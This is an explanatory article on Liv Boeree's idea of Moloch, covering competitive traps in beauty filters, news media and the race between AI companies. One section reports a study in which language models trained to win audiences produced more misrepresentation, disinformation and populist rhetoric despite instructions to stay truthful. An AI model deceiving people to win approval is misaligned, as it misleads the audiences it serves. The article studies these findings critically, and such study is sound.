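# Liv Boeree on Moloch: her videos, TED talk and Win-Win podcast about competition and AI

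## Who Liv Boeree is and where her idea of Moloch comes from

Liv Boeree (born 1984) is a British science communicator, podcast host and former professional poker player. Since about 2021 she has made videos, given talks and recorded interviews about Moloch, the name she uses for incentives that push competitors into harming the whole group, including themselves, even when none of them wants that result. She has applied the idea to beauty filters on Instagram, to news media and to the race between companies building artificial intelligence (AI). The name comes from the Hebrew Bible, and the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave it its game-theoretic meaning in a 2014 essay.

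### From poker to catastrophic risk

Boeree earned a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester and took up poker through a television show in 2005. She won the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo in 2010 and a World Series of Poker bracelet, the game's best-known trophy, in 2017. She retired from professional poker in late 2019 but returned for a tournament in December 2024 and finished fourth, winning $2.8 million.

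Twelve years of poker, a game in which every win is somebody else's loss, taught Boeree to ask whether the total gain from any contest is positive, zero or negative. She described this in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg. She also called her younger self pathologically competitive, and suspects that this is why she can play Moloch so well on camera.

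Boeree became interested in global risk through charity. In another podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she recalled that around 2014 some Swiss philosophers made the case to her and several other poker players for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. That year she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, a nonprofit that has raised more than $14 million for charities it judges effective, much of it from poker players. She has spoken about risks from AI since 2015. In 2020 she became an ambassador for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on reducing global catastrophic risks.

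So she came to Moloch as a communicator who had spent several years around people who worry about AI, not as a game theorist. She told Greenberg that she lacks the knowledge to devise mathematically rigorous solutions, but that she can offer a character and a mood.

### Alexander's essay

Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in July 2014. He starts from the second part of the 1955 poem *Howl*, where Allen Ginsberg blames the miseries of industrial civilisation on a demon called Moloch. Alexander asks what keeps producing these miseries when hardly anyone wants them, and his answer is competition that no competitor can stop.

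One of his illustrations is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs its owner $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But an owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution. That farm then earns $999, while the others earn $699. Other owners notice and do the same. Once 400 farms have switched off, the polluters earn $600 each, less than when every filter was running, and the owners who still filter earn $300. Each of those owners would still earn more by switching off, even though everyone earns nothing once all the filters are off.

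Alexander draws a general rule from more than a dozen such cases, including arms races, cancer and the spread of farming. When people compete for one thing and can get more of it by giving up something else they value, those who give it up get ahead. The rest copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone is in about the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. He lists some things that restrain this process, such as spare resources, physical limits and the ability to coordinate, and argues that technology is weakening several of them. He thinks only something strong enough to overrule all the competitors could end the process for good, and he hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

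Boeree adopted the essay's diagnosis far more than its remedy. Her own proposals are treaties, better information and changed attitudes. She told Greenberg that the essay inspired her to start making videos, and she has said it may be her favourite piece of writing of all time.

### The legend and the biblical name

Boeree usually opens with a story about a cult so obsessed with winning wars that its members sacrificed their children to a demon god for military power. In *Liv Boeree*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she placed the cult among the Canaanites or Carthaginians, around 300 BC, and added that nobody knows whether it existed.

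Scholars give a more complicated account of Moloch. Leviticus forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch, but the prohibition doesn't mention war. Readers traditionally took Moloch for a Canaanite god, and later rabbinical tradition connected the name with Greek and Roman reports of child sacrifice to the god Baal Hammon at Carthage. In 1935 the German scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued from Carthaginian inscriptions that the word originally meant a kind of sacrifice, not a god, and specialists have disagreed about it since.

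In one of those reports, the Greek historian Diodorus wrote that the Carthaginians sacrificed 200 children of noble families in 310 BC, while an enemy army threatened the city. Boeree's date may come from this account, although Diodorus describes a city in panic, not a cult bent on conquest. Her argument about incentives doesn't depend on the legend, and the moral she draws from it, that people will sacrifice what they love most to win, comes more from modern allegory. By the nineteenth century, writers were using "Moloch" for any cause that demanded excessive sacrifice.

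### The game theory she relies on

The simplest version of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Each suspect serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent. In 2007 Boeree reached the final of *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ends with a very similar game, and made the selfish choice.

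Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Boeree explained the idea to Fridman with rock, paper, scissors. If both players choose at random, playing each option a third of the time, neither can do better by switching. If one starts to favour rock, the other should throw more paper. Professional poker players now spend much of their time between games studying such strategies with software. An equilibrium can be good or bad for the players. Random play at rock, paper, scissors hurts nobody, but the fish farmers with their filters off earn nothing, and they are also in equilibrium because an owner who switches back on pays $300 and recovers $1.

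A multipolar trap is the same predicament with many players, in which all do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Boeree has renamed it the Moloch trap. Her favourite illustration is a stadium concert. A few people at the front stand up for a better view, those behind them have to stand as well, and soon the whole crowd is standing. Their view is no better than before, and it is too noisy for them to agree to sit down.

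An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction or contest, as when a factory's smoke reaches its neighbours. Game theorists call a game positive-sum, zero-sum or negative-sum according to whether the players' gains and losses add up to more than zero, zero or less than zero. Boeree also counts externalities. Chess is zero-sum by the textbook definition, but if the players part as better friends, she would call the game positive-sum, and by her accounting no real contest is exactly zero-sum. She acknowledged on Hear This Idea that this departs from classic game theory. It is one reason she prefers to speak of healthy competition, in which the rewards match what is good for the whole, and unhealthy competition, in which they do not.

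Her interviewer there, Fin Moorhouse, raised a problem with the older vocabulary, and he seems right. A game can offer large joint gains and still have equilibria in which somebody defects early, so a positive-sum game is not necessarily a healthy contest. Boeree's own terms have a problem too, because somebody has to decide what counts as good for the whole. She concedes that this takes moral philosophy, or at least a shared intuition about which outcomes are bad.

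### What Boeree changed

Greenberg asked Boeree whether Moloch could exist under a one-party state with no rivals. She answered that some people would say yes, because a dictatorship can be what is left after the most ruthless competitor has won. For simplicity, she prefers to keep the word for systems in which many agents compete. She agreed with Greenberg that a killer who enjoys hurting people is not an example of Moloch, and she told Fridman that an asteroid strike is not one either.

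Boeree still makes large claims for Moloch under this narrower definition. In 2022 she told Fridman that it was a "generator function" of existential risk, though only of some such risks. She borrowed the phrase from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of a research group on catastrophic risk. A year later she told Greenberg that Moloch was arguably the source of the world's biggest problems. She also told Fridman that competition is neutral while Moloch is negative by definition. If so, calling a situation Molochian means judging that the competition has gone wrong, and explaining why requires looking at the incentives in each case.

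Boeree's main addition to Alexander's account is psychological. The payoffs alone are enough to trap Alexander's farmers, whatever their character, but Boeree argues that a trap often needs a few people self-interested enough to make the harmful move first. She also uses "Moloch" to mean their state of mind, in which they think short-term, fixate on a single goal and cannot bear to lose. Greenberg objected that a group of altruists could be caught in the same way. She agreed for cases like the Cold War, where a government facing a rival's missiles had little choice, but said that in some other traps players' arms "aren't quite so tied". She had publicly refused to use beauty filters, for example, and gained followers as a result.

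That amends the theory by allowing for individual responsibility, and so for persuasion as a way out alongside new rules. But where refusing benefits the person who refuses, the situation was not a strict prisoner's dilemma, and some apparent traps may come from habit or a mistaken belief about what everyone else is doing.

In her videos, she also dresses up as Moloch, whom she pictures in red and black, and speaks from the character's point of view. She has given several reasons for personifying the idea. A single name lets people see how closely "tragedy of the commons", "coordination problem", "social dilemma" and "arms race" are related. People also remember stories better than abstractions, and stories have villains. She likes having "a bad guy with a name and a face", like the final boss of a video game, and Greenberg added that people rally more easily against an enemy than against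 a structure.

The risk of presenting Moloch as a villain is that audiences take it literally, or stop asking who wrote the rules. Boeree has said that Moloch has no agency and is not a real demon, only a "blind, dumb collection of economic forces". Moorhouse called it an anti-villain, since there is nobody in charge to remove. But Boeree does not always describe it this way. She told Fridman that Moloch was "pulling the strings" of the media, which is vivid but leaves out the advertisers, owners and engineers who act for particular reasons.

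### The videos, talks and podcast

The first film in the series was *Moloch: The Beauty Wars*, about Instagram filters. Boeree told Fridman, in a podcast episode released on 24 August 2022, that it had come out nearly a year earlier. She was then working on a second film, about news and social media, which was titled *The Attention Wars* at the time and came out as *Moloch: The Media Wars*.

About half an hour of the Fridman conversation is about Moloch, and this is the fullest early statement of Boeree's view. She said Moloch "masquerades as the God of win-lose" but leaves everyone worse off. She rejected the idea that technology is neutral, at least for social platforms, because their design shapes how people form groups and which ideas then spread. She would reverse the usual order by settling on values first, then on social structures to support them, and only then building the technology.

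The two also discussed who could enforce cooperation. Boeree said a central ruler can see the whole situation and compel everyone to coordinate, but that this invites tyranny. A fully decentralised system avoids tyranny but is "very vulnerable to Moloch". She did not claim to know the right balance. She ended by sketching an early version of Win-Win, a playful character she was inventing as an answer to Moloch, and said she wanted to start a podcast of that name.

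AI moved to the centre of her work in 2023. On 16 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), an interview that also covered scientific citations and new institutions. Boeree's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (2023) followed on 30 March, a 91-minute conversation with Schmachtenberger that she presented as part of the Moloch series. The podcast's launch date is slightly unclear because she later retitled the video, and its current page, Win-Win's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023), describes it as the podcast's first episode. More episodes followed that summer, and the one released in August was billed as the fifth.

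In May 2023 Boeree and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, spoke at the Summit at Sea conference about the incentives behind climate change, polarisation and the AI race. She gave her TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, at TED's meeting on AI that October, and it went online on 9 November. Her podcast, Win-Win, was still running in March 2026, when it released its 54th numbered episode.

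There is little evidence about her audience. The Schmachtenberger conversation, an hour and a half about economic incentives, had 265,987 views and about 7,500 likes on YouTube by July 2025. That is a large audience for a video of that length and subject, but view counts don't show whether people watched to the end or changed their minds. Ryan Hoover, founder of the website Product Hunt, recommended the conversation within days of its release as worth hearing "whether you agree or not".

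There are some other signs of her influence. In *Why Can't We Have Nice Things*, the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless introduced her as one of the few people teaching the subject. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who interviewed her for his newsletter in *Liv Boeree*, wrote that he had met her at the TED meeting and found her one of the most interesting people he had come across in years. At least one essayist interested in effective altruism thanks her for introducing them to the concept, and Boeree says strangers often email her with schemes for defeating Moloch. Her own contribution is hard to measure because Alexander's essay already had prominent readers. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord praised it in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, before she released her first Moloch film.

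## How the trap works in her examples of beauty filters and news media

### From the stadium to beauty filters

In Boeree's stadium example, each row that stands pushes the row behind it to stand too. She told Topol that people would rather not block anyone, but they stand because otherwise they would see nothing. Only the first few to stand gain an advantage, and it doesn't last. By the end everyone has tired legs, and anyone who sits down alone loses sight of the stage. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that only someone who can see the whole crowd could get everyone to sit down again.

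Boeree noticed the same sequence on Instagram while trying to build a following. Her photos got more likes if she wore less, and even more if she used a beauty filter, software that subtly adjusts facial features. On Hear This Idea, she said she would upload a photo she loved, see the filtered version, and no longer like the original or her own natural face. She was also misleading her fans, who compared themselves with an artificial picture and felt worse. Other influencers told her that filters made them feel terrible too, but there were too many influencers for them all to agree to stop. In her TED talk, Boeree added that the platforms have their own reason to encourage filters, which bring them more engagement and advertising revenue.

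In a simple example with numbers invented for this reference (Boeree gives none), two influencers compete for 10 units of attention, and using a filter sets the user back the equivalent of 2 units in effort and self-esteem. If both post plain photos, each gets 5. If only one uses a filter, she draws 8 units and is left with 6 after subtracting the 2, while her rival gets 2. If both use filters, they split the attention evenly and are left with 3 each. Each influencer is 1 unit better off using a filter, whatever her rival does (6 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 2), so both use one and end up with 3 instead of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and these numbers don't include the harm to followers.

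If audiences favour honesty and a lone filter user draws only 6 units, she keeps 4 after subtracting 2 for the filter, and her rival also gets 4. Each is now 1 unit better off without a filter, whatever the other does, so neither is trapped.

| | Lone filter user draws 8 units | Lone filter user draws 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One filters | 6 to the user, 2 to the rival | 4 to the user, 4 to the rival |
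| Both filter | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| What pays | Filtering, always | Staying plain, always |

The switch comes at 7 units, because a filter has to gain its user more than the 2 units she loses by using it. Boeree's own experience suggests that some influencers are already on the side of that threshold where it is better not to use filters, since she gained followers by refusing them. But this is one person's report, and she gained those followers by publicizing her refusal. An influencer who made the same announcement after many others had would probably get less attention.

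The example also assumes that total attention is fixed. If filtered photos kept people scrolling longer, and two influencers who both used filters shared 16 units of attention, each would end up with 8 minus 2, or 6, which is more than they would get with plain photos. They would have no selfish reason to want filters gone, and the harm would fall on their followers.

### What studies of filters have found

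Filters do seem to provide the advantage that starts the race. In the 2024 study *What is beautiful is still good*, people rated the attractiveness of the same faces with and without a beauty filter. The median gain was 1 point on a seven-point scale, and no face scored lower with the filter. Attractiveness ratings don't measure likes or followers, but they make Boeree's account of her own photos believable.

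The faces that people already found attractive gained the least. So if everyone uses a filter, the gaps between competitors should narrow, which partly fits her claim that the advantage vanishes. It also means that some influencers end up better placed against their competitors than before, and they would lose that improvement if everyone stopped.

A British survey found that about 90% of young women filter or edit their photos before posting, according to *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (2026).

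The evidence of harm is less conclusive. *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* (Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 403 people. Those who edited their photos more rated themselves as less attractive and had lower self-esteem. The researchers' statistical model links editing to both through comparison with other people's looks and through self-objectification, the habit of seeing one's own body as something for others to look at. But questionnaires like these can't show whether editing lowers self-esteem or people with low self-esteem edit more. The Chinese research measured the same people more than once and found associations in both directions, so anxiety about appearance may be both a cause and a result of such habits.

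In her TED talk, Boeree went further and blamed filters for body dysmorphia, a disorder that makes people preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Reporting lower self-esteem in a survey is not enough for that diagnosis.

People also have reasons to use filters that don't involve rivals. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a 2026 review, includes two surveys by Garg and colleagues, one of 468 filter users in India and one of 312 users of a single photo-editing app. Congruence with a person's ideal self predicted filter use better than ideals of attractiveness did (coefficients of 0.54 and 0.29). Someone who wants to look like her ideal self might keep using filters after all her competitors stopped.

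### News media and the Upworthy experiments

In Boeree's account, the internet let anyone publish, which increased the competition for readers. She argues that this should have improved journalism, but outlets, platforms and individual users all chase clicks because advertisers pay for views. An editor who refuses to write clickbait loses readers to those who write it. In her TED talk, she said that this reduces public trust in the press and makes it harder for people to tell what is true.

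She told Fridman that anger is the most useful emotion online because angry people comment and share, while frightened or disgusted people tend to turn away. Journalists then spread the angriest arguments on Twitter to millions of people who don't use it, an explanation she credits to Tristan Harris. She pointed out that a subscription-funded platform would earn the same from someone who visited once a month as from someone who visited 500 times. If that is right, the trap depends heavily on a business model that particular companies chose, as well as on competition.

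The best evidence on what readers click on comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that pioneered clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, which separated the effect of the wording from that of the news itself. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%.

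These are small relative changes. On average, 1.39% of people who saw a headline clicked on it, so a 2.3% increase would bring that to about 1.42%. That could still matter to a site with hundreds of millions of views. But even at Upworthy, which tested its headlines constantly and presented itself as a source of positive news, positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones.

The results for anger don't fit Boeree's account well. Angry words had no detectable effect on clicks, sad words raised them and fearful words lowered them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, supports her on sharing, reporting that anger and outrage strongly drive it within ideological networks. But it reports the same of disgust, which she thought made people turn away.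 *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) argues that the extra sharing it found rewards journalists for writing negatively.

Evidence that competition made the news worse is harder to find. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that newsrooms favoured crime and violence long before social media, so online competition may have strengthened an old preference without creating it. Upworthy's click rates fell over time. Robertson and colleagues think its style may have worked best while it was new, and under Boeree's mechanism, click rates would fall once rivals copied the style. But Facebook also changed its policies in response to Upworthy, which could also have lowered click rates. And the experiments measured clicks, so they can't show whether such headlines reduced trust in the press.

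### Language models that compete for audiences

El and Zou (2025) named *Moloch's Bargain* after Alexander's idea and looked for the same trade-off in AI. They had two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message. Another language model played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the preferred versions. In a second method, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model then checked the messages for deception and other harmful content.

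The trained models won more often in most comparisons, but most kinds of bad behaviour also became more common, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
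| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the most striking increase, at 189%, though fewer than one post in twenty contained any even then. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more readers, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. It is debatable whether populist rhetoric belongs in the table, since El and Zou acknowledge that it can reflect what voters really think.

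The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks. Qwen's sales pitches became 40% to 57% more likely to misrepresent the product while winning almost no extra customers, so some of the increase in misrepresentation may come from the training process rather than from what the audience rewarded.

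El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). In that case, the simulated audience was a fair guide to human taste. Results also depended on how the simulated people were described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou add that real users can check facts and might punish invented claims, as the honest audience does in the filter example.

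The study covers only the first half of Boeree's mechanism. During training, each model competed with its own alternative drafts, and no rival had to copy a winning trick to keep up. Upworthy's experiments have the same limit, because the site compared its own headlines. Those experiments are good evidence that audiences sometimes reward worse behaviour, but they don't show competitors copying one another until all are worse off.

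### What feeds a trap

On Clearer Thinking, Boeree used doping at the Olympics to explain when traps are most likely to form. Athletes who can't see what their rivals are doing may cheat out of suspicion. If a runner thinks each of 30 opponents has a 5% chance of doping, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is doping is about 79%. Large prizes, weak penalties and the lack of a governing body add to the temptation, and having more competitors makes it harder for them to coordinate. She told Fridman that reducing something complex to a narrow measure, such as the number of likes, also guarantees trouble in a highly competitive system.

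Filters and clickbait fit this list well. Followers can't easily tell which photos are filtered, penalties are rare, and there are millions of competitors. Oversight of AI is also patchy. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on campaign material, the company's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable barrier to training on sales pitches or social media posts.

These conditions can make a trap worse, but a trap doesn't need all of them. Fin Moorhouse remarked that nobody in the stadium lacks crucial information, because everyone can see who is standing. The Cold War, which Boeree considers one of the tightest traps, had only two main players. Better information would help her suspicious runner, who might stay clean if he knew his rivals were clean. It wouldn't help the influencers in the first version of the numerical example, who gain by filtering even when each is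 certain the other won't.

### One game or several

That difference matters because Boeree treats her examples as the same game. Most people in her stadium would rather sit as long as those in front of them do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because everyone sitting is also a stable outcome if people trust each other to stay seated. Her remark that influencers use filters because they think their rivals do suggests that they are in an assurance game too. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs.

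Some of her other examples may not be traps for the competitors at all. She says that cattle farmers clear land at the edge of the Amazon because a neighbour will do it if they don't, and that packaging companies use cheap plastic for a similar reason. But the farmers and companies may well benefit overall while other people bear most of the damage, which makes the damage an externality. One test is whether the competitors would welcome a rule that bound all of them. By Boeree's account, many influencers would. Cattle farmers might fight it, and so might social media companies if it reduced the total time people spent on their apps, so we can't assume they would cooperate just because they are described as "trapped".

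She excludes sadism and asteroids, so the concept doesn't cover everything, but its boundary is still unclear. When Spencer Greenberg asked about violent or authoritarian belief systems, she said that ideas compete to spread and that this could be Molochian, but that she couldn't answer with any certainty.

Her claim that Moloch is arguably the source of the world's biggest problems stretches the idea further. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and Boeree has raised money for bed nets, which she told Topol save a life for about $5,000 on average. But the disease is caused by a parasite, not by competition. She told Greenberg that almost every big problem makes one think "if only we could coordinate", and that this is Moloch. Malaria would fit that description, because governments could do more together to end it. But then the word covers any problem that people have failed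 to solve together, even if competition doesn't explain it. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that competition makes several large problems worse and harder to fix.

Boeree responds to the criticism that the term is too broad by saying that pollution, deforestation and beauty filters share an underlying mechanism, and that a shared name lets people see it. Moorhouse agreed that the name brings out what they have in common. This argument has some merit. Someone who has understood the stadium example can see why an editor who dislikes clickbait might still publish it, without assuming that the editor is foolish or malicious. The name also directs attention to the rewards, which are usually a good place to start.

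But the examples share a quite general pattern, in which individuals benefit from doing what harms the group. To explain or fix a particular case, one has to know who gains, who loses and how large the rewards are. In the filter example, the same two influencers were trapped when the filter drew 8 units of attention but not when it drew 6.

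## Her argument about the race between AI companies

Boeree's TED talk moves from beauty filters and clickbait to the companies building AI, where she sees the same mechanism at work with far more at stake. Boeree's diagnosis has four steps:

1. AI companies compete for computing power, funding and the best researchers.
2. A chief executive who trusts their own team to build powerful AI safely fears that a less careful team will deploy its system first.
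3. To prevent that, the chief executive speeds up, and so do rivals who reason in the same way.
4. The time comes out of slower work that doesn't get a product released, especially safety testing.

She added that most of these companies also have to satisfy investors who want quick returns, whatever the company's stated mission.

In the second step, the chief executive may be hurrying for unselfish reasons, unlike people in her earlier examples, such as the influencer who uses a filter to help herself. If somebody is going to build a powerful system anyway, it seems better for careful people to do it. But every company can believe it is the most careful, even though at most one of them is.

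Boeree thinks each new competitor makes this worse. On Clearer Thinking, she recalled that Google DeepMind was once alone in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined. She argued that the added competition pushes each company to shift resources from safety to progress, because the rewards are so big that it is hard to pursue both.

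Her argument depends on whether powerful AI is easy to make safe, as she explained most clearly to Topol in January 2024. She would welcome more competition if it were trivially easy to align such AI with what people want and to avoid accidents, because the benefits would come sooner. But if it isn't easy, or if dangerous people can get hold of these systems, competition brings the harm sooner. She had not yet seen a compelling argument that the current course was good enough for humanity.

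Misuse is a separate problem from alignment, because an AI system that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to make a pathogen. Boeree pointed out that someone who looks up bomb-making online still needs to know a good deal of chemistry to use what they find, and she worried that language models would remove that barrier. But she also feared giving a central authority control over what people may read, and said she didn't know how to avoid both dangers.

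### The leaders and the game

Boeree blames the race partly on the mindset of some leaders and partly on the game they are in. As an example of the mindset, she quoted in her talk, without naming him, what Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said about Google: "I want people to know we made them dance." She told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to be ruthless at poker. She thinks that attitude is fine in a game with clear limits, where everyone has chosen to play and outsiders lose little, but it alarms her in people building something they might lose control of.

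One boast is weak evidence of how a company makes decisions. Boeree was speculating when she suggested that some leaders were trying to resolve a childhood trauma. She said she knows several AI chief executives and deeply respects some of them. In her view, even "perfectly enlightened" leaders would face the dilemma in the second step.

An experiment gives some idea of how much the two causes matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance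 of ending after each further round.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. They found no significant effect of either. The best predictor of a player's move was the opponent's previous move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

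This suggests that the state of the game matters more than temperament, but it doesn't rule out a role for mindset. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round were more likely to choose it later, which fits Boeree's view that a few aggressive people often start a trap. Liking risk is different from wanting to crush a rival. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas Boeree worries about disasters that would hurt everyone.

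### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled such a race ten years before Boeree's talk. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

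A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they take every precaution. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

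| Enmity and information | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| *e* = 0.5, everyone knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

These results follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger. They support Boeree's claim that adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous, and they suggest that reducing hostility can help a great deal. But adding competitors can make the race safer when skill counts for much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

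The model fits less well with Boeree's view that imperfect information encourages these traps. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. If everyone knows, a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety. With two teams and *e* = 1, the risk is 50% when nobody knows and 67% when everyone does.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a different conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, one can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes a safe pace harder to keep. This model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release one system after another, than the 2013 model, in which each team chooses its safety level once and the first to finish wins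 everything.

### Has competition weakened safety work?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight sources told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and other testers only days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testing GPT-4 had taken six months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

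That is very close to the last step of Boeree's argument, though it relies on unnamed people. Faster testing can be just as good if a company automates more of it, but people involved in the testing said it had also become less thorough.

Anthropic has publicly explained a similar decision. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

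PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would "set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In 2023, Boeree had attributed almost the same reasoning to a cautious chief executive.

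Besides competition, Anthropic blamed governments for putting economic growth and competitiveness ahead of safety, Firstpost reported. A company that wants to go faster anyway can also use its rivals as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but didn't seem wrong.

Some evidence also goes against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic (2026) said that the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes sections on risk reports and external review, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept both. GovAI notes that safety frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI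 Act. So voluntary rules at some companies helped produce legal duties for their competitors too.

Given these cases, competition has probably weakened some safety commitments. The size of the effect is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how carefully a company without rivals would have tested its models. Investors might have pushed such a company to hurry too.

### Does the danger change the game?

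Some prominent AI researchers don't think AI is so dangerous. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He expects engineers to make AI safe while developing it, as they did with jet aircraft. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has since accused large technology companies of exaggerating the danger to win regulation that would hold back smaller competitors.

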